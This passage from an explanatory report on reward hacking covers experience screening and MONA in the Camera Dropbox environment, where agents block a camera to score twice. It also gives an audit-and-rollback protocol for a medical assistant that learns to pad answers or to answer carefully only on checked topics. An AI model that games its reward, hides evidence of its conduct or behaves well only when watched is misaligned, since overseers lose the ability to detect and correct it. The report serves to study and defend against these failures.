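2. Otherwise, train two temporary copies of the agent, one with the experience and one without it.
3. Score both copies using the agent's existing predictions of reward.
4. Keep the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well.

An unpunished crossing of the square fails this test because the copy that learns from it crosses more often, and the existing predictions still penalize each crossing. Over ten runs, the screened agent performed about as well as one trained on the true reward. The method also worked in three other grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks.

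If the predicted score of each copy is within ε of its true score, accepting an experience can make the resulting agent worse by at most 2ε, because the prediction could be ε too high for one copy and ε too low for the other. The method's weak point is that it requires early experience without hacks. In the grid worlds, Opryshko and colleagues obtained this experience by removing the opportunity to hack. A medical developer would need physician-checked answers that were free of padding and covered the questions the policy would later be asked.

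A medical assistant that writes a single reply has access to the question but not to whether a physician will check the reply. If physicians check only answers to cardiology questions, the policy can learn to answer those carefully and all others carelessly, even without any concept of being watched. Selecting questions for review at random from all topics prevents this.

Absent Supervisor tests whether an agent behaves well when unobserved, but not whether it will preserve evidence about its own conduct, which was the 2016 paper's specific suggestion. The Camera Dropbox environment comes closer, because the agent can choose to block a camera.

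### Exact and learned approval

Camera Dropbox is an environment built to test myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA). The agent moves boxes on a small grid, and a camera is supposed to prevent it from scoring twice, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then score again. Under MONA, the agent chooses actions that an overseer approves of now, instead of planning for rewards many steps ahead. The overseer considers the long-term consequences of those actions. Blocking the camera earns no immediate reward, so the agent has no reason to do it unless the overseer approves.

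The original experiment used exact approval, calculated from full knowledge of the environment. A real overseer would have to estimate it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced exact approval with two learned classifiers. One estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it belonged to the hack. The agent's reward was the difference between these probabilities.

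| Training signal | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| Exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| Best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The learned version did not hack, but it seldom completed the task either. This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that has barely learned the task has had little opportunity to find the hack. The comparison is also uneven, because the first two rows use the original researchers' released data from runs of about a million steps, while Heath trained the agent in the third row for 1,536 steps. Longer training might improve its performance, reveal hacking, or both.

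The results support part of the 2016 argument. The agent destroyed the evidence when its reward depended on what the camera saw, but left the camera alone when its reward came from an accurate judgement of its actions. That judgement covered every step, however, and none of these experiments shows that accurately judging 1% or 3% of episodes would have the same effect. A developer should therefore not count on occasional physician checks to make a policy open.

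### When to stop, roll back and repair

Ye and Benton found over-optimised policies hard to reverse. One likely reason is that a dominant hack leaves training with little to compare. If 99% of answers are padded, 92% of groups of eight contain only padded answers. Even a perfectly repaired grader cannot favour a plain answer in a group that has none. The developer therefore needs to catch the hack while plain answers are still common, and it helps to set the rules before training starts:

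1. **Audit early and regularly.** Save the policy after every 10,000 answers, and have physicians check 20 top-scoring answers and 80 random ones. Ten audits use 1,000 of the 1,100 labels. At the part-time panel's pace, each takes less than two days, and training should pause until the results arrive.
2. **Stop on clear evidence.** One seriously harmful answer is enough to stop, and so is the same hack in two of the 20 top-scoring answers. If the hack is in 20% of those answers, the second rule stops the run 93% of the time. If it is in only 1% of them, the rule does so 2% of the time.
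3. **Find where the fault began.** Once a physician has described it, a language model can search the saved answers for more examples, and the physician can confirm a few. The fault may have started before the audit that found it, so the developer should roll back to the last saved version in which it was still rare.
4. **Repair the grader before resuming.** Remove the undeserved credit or add the missing penalty, then test the new grader on faulty and sound answers that played no part in the repair.
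5. **Check again soon.** The policy may move on to another of the grader's errors, so the next audit should come after perhaps 2,000 answers. The 100 spare labels can pay for it.

An audit of eighty random checks will miss a fault that occurs in 1% of cases 45% of the time. But if the fault persists, four such audits have a 96% chance of including it at least once. Between audits, the developer can monitor warning signs that don't require a physician, such as the exploitation rate and the log-probability signal from the medical experiments.

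If every saved version already contains the fault, rolling back will not help, and she should restart from the original model with the repaired grader. Restarting this way worked in Ye and Benton's story experiment.
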